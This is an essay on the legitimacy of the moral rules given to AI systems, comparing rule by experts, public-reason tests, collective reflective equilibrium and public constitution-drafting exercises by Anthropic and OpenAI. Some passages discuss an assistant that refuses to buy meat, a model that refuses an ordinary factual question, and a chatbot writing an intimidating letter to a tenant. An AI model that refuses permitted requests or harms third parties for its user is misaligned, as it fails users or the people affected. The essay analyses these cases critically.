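Steingrüber and Baum consider two ways rule by experts might be wrong. One is illegitimate authority. People with authority can give others a reason to do something by telling them to do it, as a teacher can with a pupil. The other is illegitimate coercion, which means restricting people's freedom without justification.

Machines mostly raise the second problem. A car with a built-in speed limit prevents the driver from going faster without commanding the driver to slow down. The people who chose the car's rules are the ones coercing the driver, much as someone can coerce a partner by limiting what the partner can do with a bank account.

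For this to be a reason to prefer a public say to rule by experts, four things have to be true:

1. A machine's rules can coerce people.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Rule by experts cannot prevent the illegitimate coercion.

Steingrüber and Baum think each of these needs more argument than it usually gets. We can test them on a national rule that every driverless car must choose PAVEMENT in the crash case, and on one of Steingrüber and Baum's examples, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat.

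**Can the rules coerce?** Steingrüber and Baum think the assistant's refusal coerces its user no more than a vegan supermarket would, because she is free to buy meat elsewhere. If the assistant became the only practical way to shop, it would coerce her. Likewise, a passenger who dislikes PAVEMENT can take a train or drive, as long as those alternatives exist. But Steingrüber and Baum are discussing users, and C isn't one. C never chose the car and can't switch to another. PAVEMENT makes standing on the pavement more dangerous but doesn't prevent C from doing it, so "coercion" may be the wrong word. C is still owed a justification, and probably a better one than the passenger is.

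**Would it be unjustified?** The argument is that coercion is wrong unless justified, and that nobody knows the correct rule. These claims are in tension, because someone very uncertain about ethics could also be uncertain whether coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that we can be surer of some moral claims than of others. That seems right, but it also means some restrictions need no vote to justify them. Hardly anyone doubts that a car should slow down near a school or that an assistant should refuse to help a poisoner, though meat and PAVEMENT are more contested.

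Experts might also justify a contested rule by maximising expected choiceworthiness. As Steingrüber and Baum note, that justification would be only as strong as the case for the method. A small change in the scores reversed the bail decision, so a person detained on that basis could fairly ask who had chosen the scores.

Every procedure for choosing a rule, including a democratic one, relies on assumptions that somebody may reasonably reject, such as that votes should count equally. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. A parliament's voting rules are older than driverless cars, so nobody could have designed them to help PAVEMENT win. They may still be unfair, but their age removes one reason to suspect them. An assistant with users in a hundred countries has no parliament, so its maker would have to decide who votes and how.

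People with very different values may also agree on too little. Nearly everyone accepts that a car should brake for a pedestrian when the road behind is clear, but this doesn't help with the crash case. A majority vote could settle that case, but the people outvoted would live under a rule they had not agreed to.

**Are experts unable to prevent it?** In the assistant's case, they probably can prevent it. If several assistants with different rules are available, a user who wants meat can pick another one. Letting passengers choose among BRAKE, PAVEMENT and WALL also gives them more freedom, but it makes things worse for C, whose safety then depends on what strangers have chosen. Having a less scrupulous assistant available doesn't help the poisoner's victim either.

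The argument for giving the public a say is therefore strongest where a rule endangers people who cannot avoid the risk. So people outside the car have a better claim to be heard than its buyers, although a company's market research would normally start with the buyers.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough by itself, and that at least some uses of AI may need a mixture of the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all follow the same values. They divide the choice of a rule into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them. For example, a city could ask residents for reasons and let experts add any they had missed. A vendor might point out that she stands on the pavement all day, and an engineer might add that the sensors can't count people in a crowd. Elected councillors could then weigh these reasons.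 This would reduce the bootstrapping problem but not remove it, because somebody still has to assign these tasks.

### Reasons that other people could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that theorists should look mainly for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their widely different moral beliefs, rather than for the true moral principles for AI.

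Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, use this idea to criticise two popular goals for AI developers. One is to build a system that does what people intend, and the other is to build a system that is helpful, honest and harmless. They think both goals give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that the usual justification for them is of the wrong kind.

A landlord might ask a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving before her lease ends. A chatbot that follows the landlord's intentions will write it. One that tries to be helpful and harmless can't decide from those two aims alone, because helping the landlord would harm the tenant. Both people might be able to accept the principle that the chatbot will state the landlord's legal position accurately but won't bluff. The tenant can accept this because she would want the same help in answering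 the letter.

For a talk at Oxford, Gabriel (2025) described the proposal that developers should align AI with the principles that fair processes produce. He added that this reveals some neglected ways a system can be misaligned. The chatbot that writes the frightening letter may be an example, since it does what its user wants and gives the tenant's claim no weight.

This kind of argument owes a lot to Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that the state uses its power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. His idea of public reason was that, on fundamental questions, citizens should offer one another reasons that don't depend on sharing a religion or a complete philosophy of life. A rule about whom machines may kill is arguably fundamental enough to require such reasons.

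A rule can have majority support and still fail the test of public reason. If 70% of a city's voters belong to one church, they could pass a rule that cars must slow down outside its buildings but not outside other places of worship. "Ours is the true religion" is not a reason the other 30% could accept. A rule that cars must slow down wherever crowds spill onto the road would protect the same churchgoers, and everybody could accept the reason for it.

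Gabriel applied a similar standard to AI in a 2022 article on justice. He argued that when AI shapes society's basic institutions, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A court that detained people based on a score calculated by a secret method would fail the first requirement, even if the score was popular, because defendants could not examine the reasons for their detention.

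But public reason can exclude bad reasons without settling whether the city should choose BRAKE or PAVEMENT. "Fewer people will die" and "people who keep off the road should be safe from cars" are both good reasons that an opponent can understand and take seriously.

A coin toss would treat everyone equally. David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a legitimate procedure should also tend to do better than chance, and that everyone with a reasonable point of view must be able to accept that it does. He therefore objects to rule by experts. Even if some people do know better, others can reasonably dispute who they are, and knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule.

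Doing better than chance is a much weaker requirement than the near certainty derived from the jury theorem. Researchers might be able to check it for questions such as famine or war, where people widely agree on what counts as a disaster, but crash dilemmas still have no established correct answers to check against. Estlund must also say which points of view are reasonable, and a critic whose view he leaves out will not think the matter has been settled fairly.

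### Two legitimate votes that contradict each other

Suppose a parliament hears from engineers, drivers and street vendors, and passes a law requiring PAVEMENT. Five years later, the evidence about crashes hasn't changed, but the parliament decides that nobody should have to die on a pavement to save people in the road, and replaces the law with one requiring BRAKE. It follows the same fair procedure both times, so if one law is legitimate, the other is too.

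If one of these rules is morally required, one of the two laws was wrong, even if we don't know which. Members who changed their minds would normally say they had made a mistake the first time, which makes sense only if a legitimate rule can be wrong.

Legitimacy still matters in practice. While the first law is in force, a manufacturer that prefers BRAKE should campaign for repeal rather than secretly program its cars to disobey. The legislators owe a bereaved family the reasons for the law, not just the vote count, and should be willing to reconsider those reasons. But a law requiring cars to aim at members of a minority would give officials no right to enforce it, even if the vote had followed proper procedure.

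### A better car that nobody buys

Acceptance also matters for a practical reason. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out that even if ethicists agreed on the best rule for a machine, the machine would do no good if people refused to use it. People can decline to buy driverless cars or to register as organ donors. In the United States, they can elect state judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms.

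Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose human-driven cars cause 100 deaths a year in a country. Replacing them all with cars that minimise total harm would cut deaths to 20, and replacing them all with cars that favour their passengers would cut deaths to 25. If only 10% of drivers would switch to the first kind but 60% would switch to the second, there would be 92 deaths a year with the first and 55 with the second. A government that insisted on the better rule would let 37 more people die each year.

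This is a strong argument about which car to sell, but it doesn't show which rule is right. Suppose a third kind of car shifts danger from rich neighbourhoods to poor ones. It would cause 27 deaths if everyone had it, and 70% of drivers would switch to it because most people who can afford new cars live in the rich neighbourhoods. Total deaths would be about 49, the lowest of the three. If saving lives were all that mattered, the government should approve this car. Anyone who disagrees must be using some standard besides adoption and the number of deaths.

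Some people also can't opt out. Buyers can refuse a car and donors can keep their kidneys, but C can't refuse to be near a car, patients who need a kidney can't go elsewhere, and a defendant has no say in whether a court uses a score. Designing a machine so that people won't opt out therefore gives the most weight to those who can leave, who are often not the ones in most danger.

Participation in a kidney exchange does not show that its rules are right. These programmes match patients who have willing but incompatible donors, and use points to prioritise matches. Bonnefon and colleagues compare the points that two American programmes used before 2016. One gave a 17-year-old patient 2 points for age and gave a patient at the same centre as the donor 3 points. The other gave 100 points for age and 25 for being at the same centre. The programmes ranked age and distance in opposite orders, but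 both operated. If participation showed that a rule was right, both orders would have to be right.

Bonnefon and colleagues take no position on whether governments should adapt machines to people's preferences or try to persuade people to change those preferences. They say a government needs to know what people find acceptable either way, but they don't claim that popular rules are right.

A government might also worry that explaining a rule in public would put people off driverless cars and so lead to more deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues looked for this deterrent effect in a survey of Americans. Among 264 people who had never heard of crash dilemmas, those who read three of them before answering were about as willing to buy a driverless car, and thought such cars about as safe, as those who answered first. Reading three short stories is not the same as seeing a real death on the news, but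 the result doesn't support withholding the explanation from the public.

### Making the setting compulsory

A government could instead stop owners from choosing their own cars' ethics settings. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for this in *Autonomous Cars* (2017) because they thought that owners choosing out of self-interest would all end up worse off.

Suppose everyone's yearly risk of death is 10 in a million when all cars minimise total harm. A selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 1 in a million, but if everybody else chooses it, the owner's risk rises by 3 in a million.

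| Your car's setting | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 10 | 13 |
| Selfish | 9 | 12 |

The selfish setting is better for each person, whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 12 instead of 10. Making the unselfish setting compulsory prevents this, so even a selfish person has a reason to vote for it.

The argument is strongest when people's exposure is similar. For someone who rarely walks, other people's selfish settings might add only 0.5 to the risk. This person's risk is 9.5 when every car is selfish and 10 when every car minimises harm, so the compulsory setting makes them worse off. Defending the rule to them requires an appeal to fairness as well as self-interest. The street vendor may not own a car, and would then gain even more from the rule than the table suggests.

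Bonnefon and colleagues mention the precedent of bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some cars. Many regulators banned them because they disproportionately harmed people outside the vehicle, and the owners' approval was not enough to justify them.

But regulating driverless cars doesn't make anyone buy one. In the 2015 surveys, people were less willing to buy one when a law enforced self-sacrifice, and anyone who dislikes the compulsory setting can keep driving an ordinary car. The government could restrict that option by taxing or banning human driving, but that would turn the rule into coercion in Steingrüber and Baum's sense. A mandate therefore needs more political justification the more completely it solves the adoption problem.

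### What the British Parliament has decided so far

Britain has tried to provide such a justification through the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Section 2 requires the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Unlike the German statute, the Act does not rank victims or mention dilemmas.

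The Secretary of State must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. The statement then takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and the government can't authorise any self-driving vehicle under the Act until then.

In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some people had complained that this was too low for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the emerging international rules would delay cars expected to save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, because early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it.

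The sixth principle comes closest to addressing the crash case. Under it, vehicles should improve road safety "for all", minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If a danger arises anyway, the vehicle should try to minimise the potential for harm.

That could mean choosing PAVEMENT, which has the fewest expected deaths, or ruling it out because it adds risk for pedestrians. The first principle, which requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, doesn't settle the matter, because the Code bans driving on the pavement except in emergencies.

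The wording is also unclear about whole fleets. If driverless cars cut yearly deaths among vehicle occupants from 60 to 30 but raised pedestrian deaths from 40 to 44, the total would fall from 100 to 74. The department says overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would count against this fleet. But a manufacturer could argue that 4 extra deaths are not "disproportionate" to 30 fewer. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, a law firm's account of its response to the draft, Clinch and Chamberlayne criticise the wording because it has vehicles "seek to" minimise risk rather than take active steps to do so.

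The people affected could respond to the Department for Transport's first call for evidence in 2025, which received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Eleven of the organisations were safety and road-user groups, seven were vehicle or technology developers, and none was a disability group, although several respondents worried that sensors might fail to recognise wheelchair users. Still, 85% of those who answered the question wanted a principle about equality and fairness, which partly led to the sixth principle.

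The department also commissioned research by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues in which members of the public discussed the standard in workshops. Participants moderately supported it, and supported it more when they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Many found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

*Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Auto Express, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 73% of Britons felt uncomfortable about driverless cars being allowed on the roads. More than 60% expected the cars to be bad for jobs, which seemed to worry people more than safety did. An elected parliament may pass an unpopular law, so the poll doesn't make the Act illegitimate. But it suggests that Parliament and the public are partly concerned with different questions, because a statement about safe driving doesn't address an objection about jobs.

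The consultation closed in September 2026. In October, the trade association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department still had to analyse the responses and Parliament had yet to approve a final text. Later changes will face a weaker check. The government must consult again, but a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it. If a future minister accepted more risk to pedestrians in return for fewer deaths overall, the new principle could become binding without any member of Parliament voting for it.

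## Using public judgment as an input to moral argument

A government that surveys the public about driverless cars could do what most people say, or set the answers aside and follow its ethicists. It could also treat the answers as evidence in a moral argument, in which some will turn out to be good reasons and others mistakes. Philosophers have a method for arguing like this, called reflective equilibrium, though they mostly use it for one person thinking alone.

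### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Rawls outlined the method in 1951 and named it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice*. A person begins with her considered judgments about particular cases, meaning those she makes calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgments fit together. In the *wide* version, both must also fit relevant background theories, such as those from psychology.

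Suppose she accepts maximin but is certain that a car should protect ten people at a 0.50 risk of death rather than one person at 0.51. She gives up maximin and tries adding up everyone's harms. But then enough bruises could outweigh a death, which she finds absurd. So she moves to limited aggregation and has to decide how strong a claim must be, relative to a stronger one, to count against it. If other cases lead her to set the limit at two thirds, A's and B's claims of 0.50 count against C's 0.70, and she should accept PAVEMENT even if she disliked it at first. But if she is sure enough that PAVEMENT is wrong, she may raise the limit instead.

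One worry is that people could make a set of prejudices perfectly coherent. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) quotes Peter Singer's advice to forget our particular moral judgments, since they probably come from discarded religions and outdated customs. It also quotes Scanlon, who calls reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method". Scanlon has a point, because even a utilitarian who distrusts every intuition about cases must judge that suffering is bad, and no calculation supplies that judgment. Singer's warning is still a good reason to ask where each judgment came from.

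### A version for policymakers

Two people who start from different judgments can each reach equilibrium and still disagree, which doesn't help a parliament. Savulescu and colleagues therefore propose a collective version that starts from the public's judgments. They don't think policymakers should simply adopt the strongest preferences, since these vary by region and people may also prefer their own ethnic group. But ignoring the public would leave policy to moral theories that rest on the intuitions of a few philosophers, which they call "the tyranny of the unusual few". Their procedure has roughly five steps:

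1. Researchers gather public judgments from large surveys and, where feasible, from citizens' juries.
2. They screen out answers that depend on mood, question order or irrelevant wording, or that come from an unrepresentative group.
3. Deliberators test the remaining judgments against several moral theories, as well as accepted principles and guidelines.
4. Policymakers deliberate with ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and citizens about what the judgments mean and how the principles apply.
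5. They recommend a policy, which then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

A judgment gains support from each theory it fits. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, the deliberators should dismiss it, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues think a policy supported by several theories is easier to justify to people who disagree and safer under moral uncertainty.

It is hard to screen public judgments by checking what people say against what they do, as Savulescu and colleagues propose. They cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. But the two groups may differ, because women who would continue the pregnancy anyway have less reason to take the test. Behaviour can also be a worse guide to moral judgment than what people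 say. People in Bonnefon's surveys approved of self-sacrificing cars but preferred to buy cars that protect their passengers, so correcting their answers to match what they would buy would replace a moral judgment with a selfish one.

It is also unclear how to treat people who are unsure. Six of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation lacked confidence in their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers. Leaving out unsure people would make the data more stable, but it would remove some who had noticed that a case was difficult.

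### Four preferences put to the test

Savulescu and colleagues apply the procedure to three preferences from the Moral Machine and a fourth from separate research, for saving people without disabilities. They consider the Moral Machine data fairly robust. About 490,000 players answered questions about themselves, and none of the six characteristics recorded, such as age, income and religion, reversed any of the preferences. Players who relied on written descriptions also answered like those who relied on pictures.

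This screening seems too lenient. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most chose it for both gender and age. A preference that most people abandon when offered another answer seems like one the second step should screen out. Fewer people abandoned the preference for saving more lives.

| Public preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
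| More lives over fewer | For | For | Against, on a strict reading | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | For | For, if the difference is large | Against | Needs more deliberation; perhaps only large differences count |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| People without disabilities over people with them | Depends on the effect on well-being | Perhaps for, if the disability is very severe | Against | Needs more evidence; perhaps only very severe disabilities count |

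Utilitarians support saving more lives, and so would someone who didn't know which person in the crash they would be. Strict egalitarians disagree. They think each person should have an equal chance, and would toss a coin between saving one person and saving five, as the philosopher John Taurek suggested. In the Intensive Care Lifeboat study, a survey about scarce medical resources, only 2 of 109 people chose the coin toss, and Savulescu and colleagues agree with the majority.

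*Sparing the young.* A young person usually has more life ahead, which matters to a utilitarian and probably to someone behind the veil. But in the Lifeboat study, people choosing which of two infants to save mostly favoured the one who would live much longer, and tended to toss a coin when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but not over a 20-year-old. The German ban on using personal features forbids favouring the child in either case.

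Savulescu and colleagues reject a preference for sparing women, however much public support it has. They see no robust link between sex and future well-being. Someone who didn't know their own sex would want an equal chance, and the Kantian view excludes personal features. The utilitarian part of this argument is a little weak, because women usually outlive men by several years, so a utilitarian who counts years would have a small reason to prefer them. The idea that small differences shouldn't count comes from the people who tossed coins, not from utilitarianism.

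Respondents always favoured people without disabilities, even when the disability was mild. Whether a utilitarian should agree depends on how disability affects well-being. Disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, and most other people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled. Savulescu and colleagues think someone behind a veil of ignorance might toss a coin to decide between saving a blind person and a sighted one, but would strongly prefer saving a conscious person to saving one who will never regain consciousness. They leave the question open until there is better evidence about particular disabilities. A Kantian would object to making the comparison at all, whatever the evidence.

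### Whether the theories or the public do the justifying

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for cases in which some theories support a widespread judgment and others reject it. They say that a policy based on such a judgment may be legitimate but has only qualified moral justification. This is a large gap, because the theories disagree about three of the four preferences in the table and about the crash case. If 80% of a city votes for PAVEMENT, C learns nothing new from the procedure, because C already knew that the rule has public support and some good arguments behind it.

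To see whether the theories or public opinion justify a choice, we can hold the theories fixed and imagine that public opinion changed. If support for sparing women rose to 99%, the verdict would not change, so the theories decide that case. If most people wanted to toss a coin between saving one life and saving five, strict egalitarians would agree with them, and saving the larger number would no longer have a strong claim. Public judgment therefore seems to matter only where at least one serious theory supports it.

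But the verdict on numbers also depends on which version of contractualism the deliberators use. Savulescu and colleagues simplify Rawls to a choice by someone who might be anyone, which is closer to Harsanyi if the odds of being each person are equal. A contractualist who uses maximin, or who compares individual complaints as Scanlon does, chooses BRAKE in the crash case however many pedestrians are in the road. Only the utilitarian would then support counting lives, and under the procedure the deliberators should dismiss a judgment that 107 of 109 people shared. It is hard to believe that Savulescu and colleagues would accept this. They would more likely conclude that something was wrong with the theories, in which case the public's judgment would help justify counting lives.

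They also suggest weighting competing theories by how well each captures the public's views. This would settle more cases, but it counts the same opinions twice. If 70% of people want cars to spare the young, theories that agree gain weight because of that majority, then appear to support its view independently. Theories that contradict public opinion would lose influence for that reason.

This is harder to fix because collective reflective equilibrium differs from Rawls's version, in which a firm judgment can force a change in a principle. The collective version keeps the theories fixed and measures only how well each judgment fits them. That makes sense for a committee with a deadline, but it means that theorists cannot learn anything from the public.

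Van de Poel's coherentist account allows for this. He accepts the logical gap between acceptance and acceptability, but thinks each can give a reason to re-examine the other. If residents refuse a technology that ethical assessors have approved, the assessors should ask whether the residents have noticed something they missed. If residents welcome a technology that the assessors have rejected, the residents have a reason to think again. If only the street vendors object to PAVEMENT, their objection will barely show in a poll, but on van de Poel's account the assessors should still check whether they considered people who stand on the pavement all day. The account is more useful for finding mistakes than for settling disagreements, because it includes no rule for deciding which side should give way after both have reconsidered.

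### From a verdict to an algorithm

Savulescu (2025), in *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics*, uses the collective method to create an algorithm for allocating ventilators in a pandemic. Besides utilitarian and contractualist approaches, he considers two from John Harris, who also attacked the Moral Machine. Harris's "fair innings" argument gives priority to people who have not yet had a reasonable length of life, which he originally put at about 70 years. His egalitarian argument is that everybody wants the best chance of a long and good life, and that justice requires treating everybody's claim to that chance equally.

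These views can lead to different decisions. Suppose one ventilator is available for two patients. A patient of 75 has an 80% chance of surviving with it and would then live 8 years, while a patient of 45 has a 30% chance and would live 35 years. Maximising expected survivors favours the older patient. Maximising expected years of life favours the younger one, by 10.5 years to 6.4. Fair innings also favours the younger patient, while Harris's egalitarian might draw lots.

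Savulescu presents algorithmic bioethics as a way to deal with plural values and with moral judgments that vary by context. An algorithm can apply different principles in different circumstances, such as by ignoring small differences in prognosis and counting large ones. It also makes the order of the principles visible, so a patient's family can see which principle determined the decision. But writing down an order doesn't justify it, and here too the theories disagree about what it should be.

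### Writing a model's principles with the public

Developers of language models have tried something similar with the documents that tell a model how to behave. In the best-known early attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

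*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants were roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region, except that the organisers left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on proposed rules and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

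To handle disagreement, the researchers used software that divided the voters into groups with similar opinions, in this case two. They scored each statement by

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every group g

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies the rates of agreement within each group. Suppose 80% of voters are in one group and 92% of them agree with a statement, while 70% of the smaller group agrees. Overall support is about 88%, but the GAC score is 0.92 × 0.70 = 0.64, which is below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes, even though it is less popular overall. This protects a minority large enough for the software to detect as a group, but if street vendors were 1% of the voters, the software would probably include them in one of the two groups.

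The researchers made the final decisions about the public constitution. They set the cut-off to give it 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and reworded the winning statements as instructions. They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about equally well in language and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave reasons why the landing was real, while the other model gave a refusal. The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the whole political spectrum, probably because it gave opinions less often when asked.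 People may want a chatbot to behave differently from how they behave themselves.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the public model's equal or better performance as a sign that more democratic alignment is possible. The result does suggest that public drafting need not make a model worse. But lower bias would be a reason to use these rules whoever wrote them, and the experiment did little of what Savulescu and colleagues ask for after the first step. Moderators screened statements mainly for form and relevance, and nobody tested them against moral theories, so a prejudice common to both groups could have passed. Participants voted on one another's statements without properly discussing them. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left the model to make trade-offs between principles. The public wanted answers to be concise and to cover all sides, but never said which mattered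 more.

In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the 2023 experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The public didn't draft the 2026 version. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models among the authors and thank colleagues and external reviewers. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that the external reviewers numbered more than a dozen and included a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, one of the reviewers, said Anthropic had been open that its constitution did not flow "from the governed". Expert review can supply some of the moral testing that the 2023 experiment lacked, but the experts had no comparable public vote to test.

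### What OpenAI asked, and what it did with the answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public judgments with the company's existing Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each considered 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. All participants had to be able to read English. They didn't read the Model Spec. A language model applied it to rank the same answers, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

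The 80% figure only loosely measures support for the Model Spec. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's partly for that reason. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that another model might interpret the document differently.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, concentrating on preferences that participants broadly shared. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers that a participant judging one answer would have had no reason to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. This process immediately produced planned changes to the Model Spec, but no retrained model to compare with the old one. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

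This is closer to the collective procedure than the 2023 experiment was, because participants gave reasons and a further stage could overrule them. But the reviewers tested the proposals against OpenAI's safety policy and product plans, not against a range of moral theories. The exercise also doesn't meet the company's 2023 definition of a democratic process, reported by Silicon Republic, in which a broadly representative group discusses an issue and ultimately decides on an outcome. The 2025 participants neither discussed the changes with one another nor decided on them.

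The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at those reasons. The same participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For example, the criteria for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal include both avoiding religious commentary and including the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

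OpenAI tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. In a little over 60% of cases, the higher-scoring answer was the one an individual preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking in about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the crowd's average ranking better than an individual's preference, which is a familiar limit of such data. OpenAI used the scores to compare existing models and did not report training one on them.

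The full version would be useful to someone following Savulescu and colleagues because it records why people preferred an answer. A deliberator can reject a bad reason for a popular preference and look for good reasons for unpopular ones. The shorter version removes most of those conflicts before the deliberator sees them.

### Giving citizens the last word

In all these exercises, the developer chose the participants and decided what to do with their answers. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a publicly drafted constitution for a national model, with Denmark as its example, could have a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI cannot claim. A country has already settled who its voters are. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* works at a smaller scale, with tools that let any group write a constitution for an open model.

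Citizens' assemblies add the discussion that surveys leave out. In November 2025, a university centre in Lausanne held one on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The assembly also drew on a survey of 734 residents, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Its members identified five major issues, with two objectives for each and proposals for politicians and for society at large. A parliament can learn from this kind of agenda what people want it to deal with, but a programmer would still need a rule for particular cases.

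Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council that would make a more definite choice. A hundred randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from drafts submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. A government agency would first check the drafts for serious risks and missing parts. Developers who wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

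Savulescu and colleagues recommend hearing from the public first and leaving the recommendation to a smaller group with expertise. Frazier reverses this order by having experts check the options before citizens choose. Frazier's order makes it harder for officials to discard an inconvenient answer. But the agency would evaluate performance and risk, so a draft could pass its checks and still be unfair to somebody, and the council would have to notice the unfairness.

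If street vendors are 1% of the population, a random council of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none. Savulescu and colleagues suggest including the people most affected among the deliberators. This seems the better design for a rule like PAVEMENT, because one vendor can explain a danger to the other 99 members even if she can't outvote them.
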